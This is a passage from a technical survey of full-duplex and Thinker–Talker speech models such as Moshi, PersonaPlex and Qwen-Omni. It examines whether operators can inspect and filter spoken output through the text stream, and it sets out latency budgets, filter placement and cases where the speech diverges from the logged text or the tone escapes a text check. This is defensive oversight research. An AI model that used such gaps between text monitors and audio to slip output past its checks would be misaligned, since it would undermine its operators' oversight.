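1. Mimi, Moshi's codec, turns the latest 80 milliseconds of the user's audio into eight speech tokens.
2. A large network, the Temporal Transformer, takes in these tokens together with Moshi's own earlier text and speech, and predicts one text token.
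3. A much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, predicts eight speech tokens for Moshi, one after another. Each depends on the new text token and on the speech tokens already chosen.
4. Mimi turns Moshi's speech tokens into sound.

*RetroThinker* (2026), which builds on Moshi, also describes text as coming before speech. Moshi's Temporal Transformer began as Helium, a seven-billion-parameter text model that Kyutai trained for this purpose, so Moshi starts with a text model's knowledge.

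Défossez and colleagues trained Mimi's first codebook to match the output of WavLM, an existing model of speech, so that its tokens would track the sounds of words. To measure this, they tested whether, for example, one recording of "beg" was closer to another "beg" than to "bag". The error rate fell from 23.3 to 6.5 per cent, but the audio got worse because the remaining codebooks had to make up for what the first one no longer captured. They then ran the first codebook alongside the other seven instead of ahead of them, and added the results together. This recovered much of the lost sound quality, and the error rate rose only to 8.1 per cent.

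Moshi is full duplex, so its two audio streams, one for the user and one for itself, run all the time, with no explicit marker for whose turn it is. When Moshi is silent, it still produces speech tokens, which decode to near-silence.

Kyutai calls the text stream an "inner monologue". The name suggests private reasoning, but the stream contains the words that Moshi is about to say. Text is sparser than sound, so most frames have nothing to write. Moshi fills them with a padding token, which makes up about 65 per cent of the stream in English conversation, and a different token announces that the padding is about to end. Suppose that Moshi is saying "ten o'clock", that "ten" starts in frame 20 and "o'clock" in frame 24, and that the tokeniser splits "o'clock" in two:

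| Frame being processed | Text token | Sound that is now complete |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | end of padding | frame 18 |
| 20 | "ten" | frame 19 |
| 21 | padding | frame 20, the start of "ten" |
| 22 | padding | frame 21 |
| 23 | end of padding | frame 22 |
| 24 | "o'" | frame 23, the end of "ten" |
| 25 | "clock" | frame 24, the start of "o'clock" |

Moshi predicts seven of the eight speech tokens one frame late, which made the speech more stable but makes the sound lag by one frame. The resulting delay is 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice.

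### What the text stream does for the speech

Défossez and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without the text stream and, in one experiment, had each version continue a three-second recording. They transcribed the results and used a separate text model to score how predictable the words were, since incoherent speech produces improbable text. With the text stream, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 3.65 to 2.77 (lower is better). The transcripts also grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, which matters because weak speech models tend to fall silent.

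The effect on spoken questions was larger still:

| Version | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without the text stream | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Moshi with the text stream | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, answering in text | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

Accuracy roughly tripled with one more token per frame, 17 instead of 16. The text stream evidently gives the speech access to what Helium learned from text, though much is still lost, especially on TriviaQA's longer and more awkwardly phrased questions.

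GSLM2 has since weakened the case that a speech model needs text to learn a language. In all four tests that Higuchi and colleagues compared, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GSLM2 outscored the 7-billion-parameter Moshi trained only on audio. But in those tests a model chooses between recordings, and the advantage of Moshi's text stream was clearest when the model had to answer questions.

The text stream also made it possible to build a speech recogniser and a synthesiser from the same design. For recognition, the audio runs two seconds ahead of the text, and the program feeds in a real recording while the model writes the matching words. For synthesis, the text runs two seconds ahead of the audio, and the program supplies the words while the model produces the sound. The model still determines the padding, and therefore the rhythm, but whenever it predicts a word, the program inserts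 the next word of the script instead.

On LibriSpeech, the recogniser had a word error rate of 5.7 per cent, against 3.6 for a specialised streaming system. Transcripts of the synthesiser's speech had a word error rate of 4.7 per cent. Défossez and colleagues got these results without changing the architecture or the loss function, but they trained a separate version for each delay. The conversational Moshi has a delay of zero, so neither error rate applies to it directly.

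### Testing the text stream as a means of inspection

At launch, Kyutai (2024) described the transcript on Moshi's screen as part of the model itself, rather than a recogniser's output or a synthesiser's input. It therefore doesn't fit exactly into either category, source text or recovered transcript. How useful it is to an inspector depends on how early it appears and how strongly it controls the sound.

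Moshi writes the first token of a word only about 80 milliseconds before the sound of that word can begin, as the table of frames shows. The text for the end of a longer word is available slightly further ahead of its sound, because Moshi writes one token per frame and a word usually takes longer to say than its tokens take to write. Numbers are harder to filter because Moshi's tokeniser splits them into single digits. If the stream writes a dose as "150", a filter receives "1", then "15", and only in the third frame "150".

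This is enough time for the operator to apply a simple rule, such as setting the probability of a forbidden token to zero before Moshi picks one. It is far too little time to judge a sentence, because Moshi hasn't generated the rest of it yet. The operator could hold back the audio for two seconds, which at 150 words a minute would let a filter see about five words ahead. But Moshi would then take about ten times as long to respond, and a user who interrupted would be reacting to words Moshi had produced two seconds earlier.

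Whether the text controls the sound is harder to settle. In each frame, Moshi's predictions have this form:

P(text, speech | past) = P(text | past) × P(speech | past, text)

Here "past" includes everything both sides have said so far. The last term allows the text to affect the speech but doesn't guarantee that it will. If Moshi had learned to ignore the text token, P(speech | past, text) would equal P(speech | past). The text might still match the speech most of the time, because Moshi would predict both from the same past.

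Changing the text can separate the two possibilities, and it gives good evidence of some control. Défossez and colleagues report that forcing the end-of-padding token makes Moshi start talking at once, and they used this to trigger its answers in the question tests. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes the same method. This shows that the text stream affects when Moshi speaks. In the synthesiser, text can also determine the words, at least when it has a two-second lead and the model has trained with that lead. The natural next experiment is to replace "ten" with "eleven" in the conversational model's text many times and count how often the voice says "eleven", since neither published result includes that count.

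Moshi's training gives reason to expect that the text stream controls the speech imperfectly. In the first stage of audio training, Défossez and colleagues hid the text tokens 30 per cent of the time, so the model also learned to speak without them. They also randomly shifted the text by up to 0.6 seconds in either direction relative to the audio, so it often came after the sound it described. Whisper transcribed most of the training data, and wherever it got a word wrong, Moshi learned from text that didn't match the speech.

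Moshi's text and audio streams do sometimes disagree, though the clearest published examples involve noise rather than words. Défossez and colleagues compressed Moshi by storing its weights with fewer bits, then looked for stretches in which the audio stream was busy but the text stream contained only padding, so that someone reading the text log would think Moshi had been silent. These stretches made up at most 0.1 per cent of the output before compression and 5.9 per cent in one 3-bit version.

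Even text that matches every spoken word doesn't show how the words were said. Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi on 92 speaking styles, including sarcastic, terrified and whispering, but tested it for toxic content using only the text it produced. Moshi's safety score was 83 out of 100, in the middle of a group of text models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers acknowledge that irony and tone also carry meaning, so a sentence that passes this test could still be threatening when spoken. The text can't show a change of voice either. Using a speaker-recognition model, they found that 1.3 per cent of Moshi's segments in 100 hours of generated conversation sounded closer to the other speaker's voice than to its own.

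Moshi has no text stream for the user's speech. Défossez and colleagues left it out because transcribing the user in real time would be difficult, and because relying on an outside recogniser would defeat the purpose of an end-to-end model. If a patient asks for "fifteen" milligrams and Moshi's text stream contains "fifty", the auditor can check what the patient said only by listening to the recording.

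A good record of a Moshi conversation needs the audio of both sides as well as the text stream. If the exact speech tokens matter, for example to replay a decision, the operator has to save them during the call, because re-encoding Mimi's audio reproduces the original token only about 77 per cent of the time in the first codebook and about 30 per cent in the eighth.

### What PersonaPlex and other successors changed

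Because Kyutai released Moshi's weights, other groups have been able to adapt it. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) trained it further on Japanese conversation and kept Mimi and the parallel streams. Nvidia's *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) matters more for control because it replaced Moshi's single voice and role with ones that can be set at the start of a conversation, without altering the architecture.

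Roy and colleagues set the voice and role by filling Moshi's streams before the user speaks. First, a short voice sample goes into the model's audio stream while the text stream contains padding. Then a written description of the role goes into the text stream while the audio stream stays silent. A steady 440 Hz tone replaces the user's audio during both steps. The role might be an agent for a named health insurer, with a list of plans and prices. Roy and colleagues started from Moshi's weights and trained on about 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation, which took six hours on eight GPUs.

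PersonaPlex follows instructions far better than Moshi. GPT-4o scored answers to 350 customer-service questions, which included requests the agent can't fulfil and questions about details in its instructions. PersonaPlex averaged 4.48, Moshi 1.75 and Google's Gemini 4.73. The similarity between the sample voice and the model's voice was 0.10 for Moshi, 0.57 for PersonaPlex and 0.65 for the version of PersonaPlex Nvidia released.

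The role description helps an inspector because it is readable and exists before the call, so an operator can review or change it without time pressure. The scores show that it strongly affects what the model says. But it only guides the speech in general terms, and the model still picks each word as it speaks.

PersonaPlex also puts its written prompt in the text stream, and the model has learned not to say it aloud. During the call, the same stream contains the words the model speaks. A log has to mark where the prompt ends and the speech begins, or a reader could mistake confidential instructions for something the caller heard. The log should also include the voice sample, since the role description doesn't identify the voice the model copied.

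The released PersonaPlex is also better at waiting for the user to finish. In a test with synthetic pauses, it started talking in 35.8 per cent of the user's pauses, compared with 98.5 per cent for Moshi. Neither the waiting nor the role description gives a filter more time once the model starts to speak, because PersonaPlex still produces one text token per frame, as Moshi does.

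## Qwen's Thinker–Talker models

Moshi generates the text for a word about 80 milliseconds before the word's sound can begin. In the design from Alibaba's Qwen team, the text can be seconds ahead of the speech. One network, the Thinker, takes in text, audio, images and video and generates a text reply. A second network, the Talker, turns the reply into speech tokens while the Thinker is still generating it.

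The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth, which makes the Talker sound simpler than it is. In the next version, Qwen3-Omni, the Talker is a language model with 3 billion parameters (the Thinker has 30 billion), and it receives more than the text of the reply. Its other inputs have changed from version to version, which affects how much of the speech an operator can control by editing the text.

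### What passes from the Thinker to the Talker

Qwen2.5-Omni, released in March 2025, gives the Talker both the text tokens that the Thinker picked for the reply and the Thinker's internal representation of each token. This representation is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the token and everything before it.

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* explains why the Talker receives both the Thinker's internal representations and its text tokens. The Talker starts to speak before the reply is complete, so it needs the internal representations to indicate the tone to come. But they group words by meaning rather than by sound. "Buy" and "purchase" might look much alike, and without the text tokens the Talker could say the wrong one. The Talker speaks everything the Thinker writes, which according to *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) includes the full chain of reasoning when the model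 works through a problem.

In Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025, the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of text. It receives the text itself, along with the Thinker's representations of audio and visual input. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* argues that text tokens and their embeddings carry effectively the same information. The Talker still needs the audio and visual features for tasks such as translating someone's speech while keeping their prosody and timbre (the characteristic sound of a voice).

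Qwen3.5-Omni followed in April 2026. Its Talker has much the same inputs, but text and speech tokens now alternate in a single sequence instead of running on two parallel tracks. The same sentence takes different numbers of text and speech tokens, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) attributes the two-track design's skipped words, wrong pronunciations and unclear numbers to this mismatch.

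| The Talker receives | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the current reply | yes | yes | yes, interleaved with speech tokens |
| Thinker's internal representations of that text | yes | no | not among the listed inputs |
| Audio and visual features | yes | yes | yes |
| Conversation history | yes | yes | yes |
| Its own system prompt | not described | yes | yes, and it can include a voice sample |

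### Editing the reply before the Talker speaks

Suppose the Thinker answers the clinic's caller with "Would ten o'clock suit you?" and the clinic's software changes "ten" to "eleven". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the software would also have to run the edited sentence through the Thinker again. Otherwise, the Talker would receive the token for "eleven" with an internal representation that the Thinker computed for "ten".

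Deleting text has a similar problem. If a filter removes the second sentence of a reply, the representations of the first may already reflect what the Thinker was about to generate. The Qwen team included these representations because they give some indication of what comes next.

In Qwen3-Omni, software can replace the Thinker's text alone, which the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* presents as an advantage of the new design. Outside programs, including safety filters, can intervene in that text and then "supply text to the Talker via controlled preprocessing". This makes Qwen3-Omni similar to a pipeline, because the Talker has no other source for what the new reply should say. However, two kinds of information still reach the Talker without passing through the text.

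During a live conversation, the Thinker processes the user's input in chunks and immediately passes the audio and visual features of each chunk to the Talker, before writing any of the reply. These features therefore can't reflect a choice the Thinker makes while writing, such as "ten", but they can contain information about the caller's irritation, voice and surroundings, and perhaps the caller's words. A filter that checks only the reply text can approve "Of course" without any information about how the Talker will respond to the caller's tone.

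The Talker also has access to the conversation history. If a filter replaces a forbidden reply but the software keeps the original in the history, the Talker will receive the forbidden text on the next turn. It wouldn't normally read old text aloud, but an operator would do better to put the replacement in the history that both networks use and keep the original in a separate log.

The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the link between Thinker and Talker in vLLM-Omni, an open-source program that runs Qwen3-Omni and many other models. The Thinker sends the Talker hidden states (internal representations) from a selected layer, embeddings of the prompt, some special embeddings for speech, and token numbers that help set the length of the Talker's prompt. The report doesn't specify whether the hidden states cover only audio and visual input, as the Qwen team's account implies. A filter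 that changed the token numbers but not the embeddings might not change the speech at all. The operator can test this by changing "ten" to "eleven" at the link and listening to the result.

### How long a check would take

The Qwen team calculated how soon Qwen3-Omni can start to speak. Processing the last of the user's audio takes 72 milliseconds, the Thinker's first text token 88, and the Talker's first speech token 57. A small extra network needs 14 milliseconds to fill in the remaining codebooks for that frame, and the decoder needs 3 to turn it into sound:

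72 + 88 + 57 + 14 + 3 = 234 milliseconds

The Thinker generates about 75 tokens a second, while English speech uses only three or four. A 15-token sentence takes 0.2 seconds to generate and four or five seconds to say. If the operator holds the sentence until a filter has checked all of it, the caller waits about 200 milliseconds longer, plus the filter's processing time. With a filter that takes 100 milliseconds, the first sound would come after roughly 530 milliseconds instead of 234.

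Checking later sentences need not add delay. In the four seconds the Talker spends on the first sentence, the Thinker can write another 300 tokens, more than most spoken replies contain. The filter could read the rest in that time and stop the reply before the second sentence. As in a pipeline, protecting the first sentence as well requires holding the complete reply, which would take about 0.8 seconds for 60 tokens.

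These figures are theoretical, and they get worse when a server handles several conversations at once. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the speeds in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Qwen3.5-Omni comes in a smaller Flash version and a larger Plus version.

| Model | Conversations at once | First audio | Time to write 15 tokens | Sum, before the filter's own time |
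|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 234 ms | 200 ms | 434 ms |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4 | 728 ms | 238 ms | 966 ms |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6 | 1,172 ms | 283 ms | 1,455 ms |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 1 | 235 ms | 84 ms | 319 ms |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 8 | 352 ms | 144 ms | 496 ms |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 1 | 435 ms | 261 ms | 696 ms |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 8 | 955 ms | 500 ms | 1,455 ms |

The sums are slightly too high, because the time to first audio already includes the first text token. The Qwen team also warns against comparing Flash and Plus directly, since it gave them different computing resources. Even so, most of the added delay on a busy Qwen3-Omni server comes from the load. As the server goes from one conversation to six, the delay from holding a sentence rises by less than half, while the time to first audio increases fivefold.

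Measurements on real hardware support the figure for a single conversation. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* describes tests of Qwen3-Omni with 2,500-token text prompts and requested replies of 900 tokens. On two Nvidia H200 processors, the first audio arrived after an average of 242 milliseconds with one request, 320 with four and 1,065 with 32. An experimental version of the software cut the delay with 32 requests to 500 milliseconds. Spoken conversations may start more slowly, because in a separate test with audio input, the Thinker's first text token took 272 milliseconds, compared with 96 for a single written request.

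In the same report, with the speech stages switched off, the Thinker finished a 900-token reply on this hardware in 3.8 seconds, or about 240 tokens a second. At that speed, a 15-token sentence would take about 60 milliseconds. With 32 requests at once, each reply took 13.7 seconds, or about 210 milliseconds for every 15 tokens. The estimate of 200 milliseconds is therefore closer to the time on a busy server than on an idle one.

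The Talker also generates speech faster than it is played. Qwen3-Omni takes about 37 milliseconds to generate each 80 milliseconds of speech, so two seconds into playback it could have another two seconds ready. An operator could run speech recognition on this reserve to look for the Talker's mistakes, without delaying the start of the reply. The first words would get the least protection, because they play before a reserve has built up.

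### The order of text and speech in Qwen3.5-Omni

Qwen3.5-Omni follows a rule for mixing text and speech tokens, which the Qwen team calls Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment (ARIA). At any point in the sequence, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far may not exceed the ratio for the whole item. If an item has T text tokens and S speech tokens in total, and its first part contains t and s of them, the rule is:

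s / t ≤ S / T

Take a sentence with 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens. The overall ratio is 5, so s can never be more than 5t:

| Text tokens so far | Most speech tokens allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 |

The sequence must start with text. If each speech token represents 80 milliseconds, as in Qwen3-Omni, the model can produce up to 0.4 seconds of sound after the first text token before it needs a second. By the middle of the speech, the sequence must contain at least half the text.

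The rule doesn't limit how much text can come before the speech. All 20 text tokens could come before all 100 speech tokens. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the design supports a text prefix of any length followed by coherent speech. In principle, an operator could wait until the whole sentence passes a check, then put all of it before the speech.

However, the rule concerns proportions and doesn't match each word with its sound. Suppose the sentence opens with short words that take one text token and two speech tokens each. After the first text token, the rule allows five speech tokens, which is enough for the first two words and the start of the third, although the second and third haven't appeared as text. This is probably rare, because the Talker would have little basis for saying those words, but ARIA alone doesn't rule it out. With slow words, speech may have to wait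 for later text. If the sentence opens with "150" as a single text token that takes 15 speech tokens to say, the model must have two more text tokens before it can finish the number.

The final ratio is known for a recording in the training data but not for a reply still in progress, so during a conversation Qwen3.5-Omni presumably follows a pattern it learned in training. Anyone who wants to rely on the text coming first would need to measure the order in real output. A saved copy of the sequence would show exactly which text tokens preceded each speech token.

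### A separate prompt for the voice

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the conversation starts. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker and Talker can each have their own. The clinic could tell the Thinker to keep replies short and never recommend a dose, and tell the Talker to speak calmly. As with PersonaPlex's role description, staff can review both prompts before a call.

In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Talker's prompt can also include a sample of someone's voice, encoded as speech tokens. The model then imitates that voice without further training, even in languages that aren't in the sample. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares the model with products from MiniMax and ElevenLabs in 20 languages, using a program that scores how similar two voices are. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus scored highest in 15 of the languages. In English, it scored 0.833, MiniMax 0.756 and ElevenLabs 0.613.

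A check on the Thinker's text doesn't cover the voice, so the same sentence would pass whether the Talker spoke it in the clinic's usual voice or imitated a patient's doctor. The operator therefore needs a separate rule about who may set the Talker's prompt. As with PersonaPlex, the operator also needs to log the voice sample, here as audio because nobody can recognise a speaker from a list of token numbers.

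*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) shows how far the two controls can be separated in a much smaller open Thinker–Talker model, with about 0.1 billion parameters. Gong asked the model the same questions in 12 voices, changing only the speech tokens from each voice sample and a list of 192 numbers describing the speaker. The Thinker's prompt and the Talker's weights stayed the same. Gong then compared the output with each sample using CAM++, an existing speaker-recognition model. The similarity averaged 0.65 for the five voices that come with the model and 0.57 for seven that were not used in training.

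The Talker's prompt doesn't fully determine the delivery. Qwen3.5-Omni lets users change the voice's volume, speed and emotion by asking, and its Talker also adjusts them in response to the conversation. A caller could therefore move the voice away from the clinic's chosen style without either prompt changing, and only the recording would show the difference.

### How closely the speech follows the text

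Checking the text protects the caller only if the Talker speaks that text accurately. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* acknowledges that wrong labels and mispronunciations in the speech data led the model to hallucinate. To address this, the Qwen team collected good and bad spoken versions of the same text, ranked them by word error rate and misplaced pauses, and trained the Talker to prefer the good ones.

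*Speech-Omni-Lite* (2026), an outside study, put spoken questions to seven models, transcribed their spoken answers with Whisper, and compared each transcript with the text the same model had written. It also used GPT-5 to mark both the spoken and written answers. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest average mismatch of the seven, at 2.42 per cent of words.

| Test set | Mismatch between Qwen2.5-Omni's text and speech | Correct in text | Correct in speech |
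|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 0.99% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Web Questions | 1.68% | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| TriviaQA | 1.47% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 5.54% | 71.7% | 67.2% |

Some of this mismatch comes from Whisper, so the Talker's own error rate is probably lower.

The other models had average mismatches from 4.9 to 48.3 per cent. The worst was Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose score on AlpacaEval fell from 64 per cent in text to 14 per cent in speech. Someone who read only its text log would badly misjudge what users heard.

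Speech-Omni-Lite is also a Thinker–Talker model, with a mismatch of 18.5 per cent. Its speech generator works from the language model's hidden states and receives no text tokens. The high mismatch fits the Qwen team's argument that hidden states alone leave the choice of word uncertain, but it is weak evidence. The model also had far less speech training than Qwen2.5-Omni, and its developers attribute part of the problem to artificial question-and-answer data. The lack of text tokens matters more for control than the error rate does, because an operator could not change the speech by editing the written reply unless the language model processed the edited text again.

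Gong's model has the same limitation, since its Talker reads the Thinker's state at a middle layer together with the speech tokens so far. Gong transcribed the model's speech and found that about 9 per cent of characters differed from the Thinker's text. Narrowing the Talker from 768 numbers per position to 384 raised this to 28 per cent, so a Talker that is too small can misspeak a sentence even when the Thinker's text is good.

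Gong's results also show that such a comparison can raise false alarms. When the model gave the speed of light, the Thinker wrote the number in digits and the recogniser apparently wrote it in words, so the error for that answer was 141 per cent. *MGM-Omni* (2025) deals with this by comparing each transcript with two versions of the text, one as written and one with expressions such as "5%" spelled out, and keeping the lower error. A clinic that monitored its Talker by speech recognition would need something similar, because times and doses are often written in digits.

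The published error rates for the newer Qwen models come from a simpler task, in which the model reads a given text in a sample voice. On a common English test, the rate fell from 2.33 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni to 1.39 for Qwen3-Omni and 1.26 for Qwen3.5-Omni Plus. The task involves no irritated caller or earlier conversation, so it doesn't test whether the inputs that bypass the text can make the speech differ from the text. The improvement from Qwen3-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni Plus can't be credited to ARIA alone, since much else changed too.

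The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* also shows how much of an error rate can come from the recogniser. In Urdu, the error rate was 14.8 per cent for the model's speech and 17.8 per cent for the reference recordings. The recordings had the higher rate in all nine languages in that test. In such languages, an automatic comparison between text and speech would raise so many false alarms that a person would have to listen anyway.

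A model can also fail by adding extra speech. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* describes a faster configuration for MiniCPM-o 4.5, another developer's model with similar stages. In this configuration, the model added unrelated speech after the intended sentence in 13 per cent of its outputs, and its word error rate was 12.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent in the standard configuration. The report doesn't identify which stage failed. If it was a speech stage, a text filter would have checked the intended sentence but not the added speech. The weights were the same in both configurations, so operators should repeat their tests whenever they change the software that runs a model.

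### Where a filter could run

No published account appears to describe a safety filter between a Qwen Thinker and its Talker. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* describes none, though the software has places where one could be added. According to the earlier paper *vLLM-Omni* (2026), each stage of a model has its own preprocessing function, which developers can customise. The Talker's function could send the text to a filter and wait for the result.

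The software can move data between stages in two ways. In the faster one, a stage sends its output directly to the next stage in small chunks as it produces them. These chunks bypass the central program that manages requests, so a filter there would miss them. In the slower one, a stage finishes its whole output before passing it on, which suits a check on the complete reply.

In measurements, switching off chunks increased the total time for a 900-token reply from 18.5 to 25.1 seconds for a single request, and from 72.6 to 136.6 seconds for 32 simultaneous requests. Holding back only the text should add less time, because switching off chunks also made the decoder wait for the Talker.

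Installing a filter requires control of the server. A developer who sends requests to a vLLM-Omni server can receive both the Thinker's text and the audio, but the data passed between the stages never goes through the developer's application. Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and add a filter. Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni as an online service, so the company is in the best position to add a filter to that model.

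Developers without that access could request only text from the model, check the reply and send it to a separate synthesiser. When a request is for text only, vLLM-Omni skips the Talker. Qwen3-TTS, the same team's synthesiser, can start speaking in about 20 to 40 milliseconds when the server isn't busy. This setup gives developers the same control over the words as any other pipeline. The caller's tone would no longer influence the voice unless the Thinker described it in text.

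In vLLM-Omni, the live connection for Qwen3-Omni is turn-based and gives the caller's device no way to confirm what it has played. If the caller hangs up halfway through a reply, the operator's text log will still contain the whole reply, including the part the caller never heard.

A text filter has no access to the sound, wherever it is placed. *AudioGuard* (2026) therefore combines a text checker with a separate one for the waveform. The test of the text checker left out non-speech sounds because they don't appear in transcripts. The paper also tests Qwen3-Omni as a judge. It correctly judged whether the content was safe in 82 per cent of the paper's speech recordings, but its accuracy on the waveform test was only 25 per cent. The tests involve different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the second is low enough to be a reason not to use Qwen3-Omni to supervise its own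 tone of voice.

A robot's movements are another output that a text filter can miss. *XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Thinker–Talker design with an Actor, a third component that produces gestures and facial expressions. The Actor uses the internal states of both the Thinker and the Talker, as well as the text tokens, so that a robot can point at an apple while it says where the apple is. If a filter changed "left" to "right" in the reply, the Talker would say "right", but the arm might still point left, because the Thinker computed its internal states for the original sentence.

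## Models that write text before or while they speak

In Moshi's text stream and Qwen's Thinker–Talker models, the readable text consists of the words the listener is about to hear. Two experiments from August 2025 added text the listener never hears. One model writes what the user said before it composes a reply, and the other writes its calculations between the words it speaks. Both use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps that become part of the input for its answer.

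### A cascade inside one model

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a single model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow the steps of a pipeline. Given the user's audio, it writes a transcript, then a text reply, then speech tokens. The model had already been trained on recognition, text prediction and synthesis as separate tasks, and the researchers kept the prompt for each step similar to the one used in that earlier training. They attribute to this similarity the model's ability to learn from only about 300 hours of conversation from Switchboard, a collection of real telephone calls, or about 2,000 hours from Fisher, a similar collection.

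The main baseline is the same model trained to produce speech directly from the user's audio. Arora and colleagues scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words a reply shares with the reply a person gave in the original call.

| System | Switchboard | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Text model, given a correct transcript | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Speech model, straight to speech | 10.5 | 11.3 |
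| Speech model with chain of thought | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| The same, before software cleaned up the written reply | 12.3 | 14.6 |

The abstract reports a gain of over 1.5 ROUGE-1 points without naming the comparison. The full system gained 3.7 points on Switchboard and 6.3 on Fisher. The abstract's figure is closer to the 1.8 points the model gained on Switchboard before the clean-up, which removed hallucinated text and limited the reply's length. ROUGE-1 is a crude measure of conversation because a good reply may share no words with the one the person gave. Perplexity, which is high when a text model assigns the words a low probability, shows the difference in coherence more clearly. On Switchboard, it was 302 for the direct model's speech and 28.5 with the chain of thought.

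The clean-up also gives some evidence that editing the text can control the speech. Software edited the reply after the model wrote it and before the model spoke it, and the transcribed speech had the same ROUGE-1 scores as the edited text.

However, its speech followed the text closely only when the researchers generated ten spoken versions of each reply, transcribed them with a speech recogniser, and kept the one whose transcript best matched the text. This gave a word error rate of 13.6 per cent on Switchboard, compared with 42.0 per cent without the selection. The version without selection apparently also used poorer voice samples, but these alone raised the rate only to 15.1 per cent. A live service would have to generate and transcribe all ten versions before playing one, or accept more errors.

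This design restores the stages of a cascade, but with an extra connection between them. The last step of each looks like this:

Cascade: P(speech | reply, voice sample)

Chain of thought: P(speech | reply, voice sample, transcript, user's audio)

The extra inputs may help with tone. Arora and colleagues ranked four systems by how closely the emotion in their speech matched that of the human reply. The chain-of-thought model had the best average rank, 1.77, compared with 2.57 for a fine-tuned cascade three times its size. But as in Qwen's Talker, the user's audio can affect the speech without passing through the text.

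The transcript is also weaker evidence than in a real cascade, because the model writes its reply from the transcript and the audio together. Its word error rate was 17.6 per cent on Switchboard and 19.5 per cent on Fisher. Substituting correct transcripts left ROUGE-1 at 12.3 on Switchboard and raised it only from 14.6 to 15.0 on Fisher. The researchers take this as a sign that the replies are robust to recognition errors, but that may be because the replies don't depend much on the transcript. If a patient asks for "fifteen" milligrams and the model transcribes "fifty", the reply could still contain the right dose. Changing the number in the transcript, as with Moshi's text stream, would show an auditor whether the reply depends on it.

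The steps run in sequence, so the delay is similar to a cascade's, and a filter can check the whole reply before any sound is produced. A full-duplex version leaves the filter much less time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided the conversation into short blocks of fixed length. In each block, the model writes that block's fragments of the transcript and reply, then speaks, so a filter would see a few words at a time. One variant writes only the transcript and speaks without first writing its reply.

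### Reasoning between the spoken words

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* uses a Thinker–Talker model to reason while it speaks. Its Thinker alternates between two tokens for the Talker to speak and eight silent reasoning tokens. The developers chose this ratio because a model of this size generates about 100 tokens a second, and they considered 20 of them enough for smooth speech, which leaves 80 for reasoning.

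Suppose a patient says, "I take three tablets a day and I have twelve left. How many more do I need for fourteen days?" If every word, number and sign is one token, the Thinker's output might look like this:

| Cycle | Spoken | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let me | 3 a day × 14 days = 42 |
| 2 | work that | has 12 left , so 42 − 12 |
| 3 | out . | = 30 ; check : 30 + 12 |
| 4 | You need | = 42 , correct . Answer 30 tablets |
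| 5 | thirty more | (padding) |
| 6 | tablets . | (padding) |

The slow opening is deliberate, because a reply that began "You need thirty" would commit the model to a number in the second cycle, before it had calculated one. To prevent this problem, which the developers call anticipation drift, they wrote training replies that open with a few words that say little, while the reasoning starts the calculation immediately. They then joined the two streams in the 2:8 pattern, had a GPT model check that no result appeared in the speech before the reasoning supported it, and discarded the examples that failed.

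To build the training set, the developers took three million maths problems from existing text collections, rephrased them for speech and turned them into audio with a synthesiser. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and trained it in five stages. The first adapted the model to the new components, and the second trained it on maths with the reasoning before the answer. The third and fourth taught it the alternating pattern, first in text and then with spoken questions, and the last trained the Talker.

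The silent tokens are useful for inspection because they arrive early. In the example, "30" is the 24th token, so it exists after about a quarter of a second. Seven words come before "thirty" in the speech, and they take 2.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Leaving aside padding, markers and the Talker's own delay, a program would have about two and a half seconds to compare the number with the patient's prescription. The software that runs the model already inserts a marker at every switch between spoken and silent tokens, so an operator could add a check there. The log has to keep those markers for the same reason that a PersonaPlex log has to mark off the prompt.

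### Comparing this with thinking first

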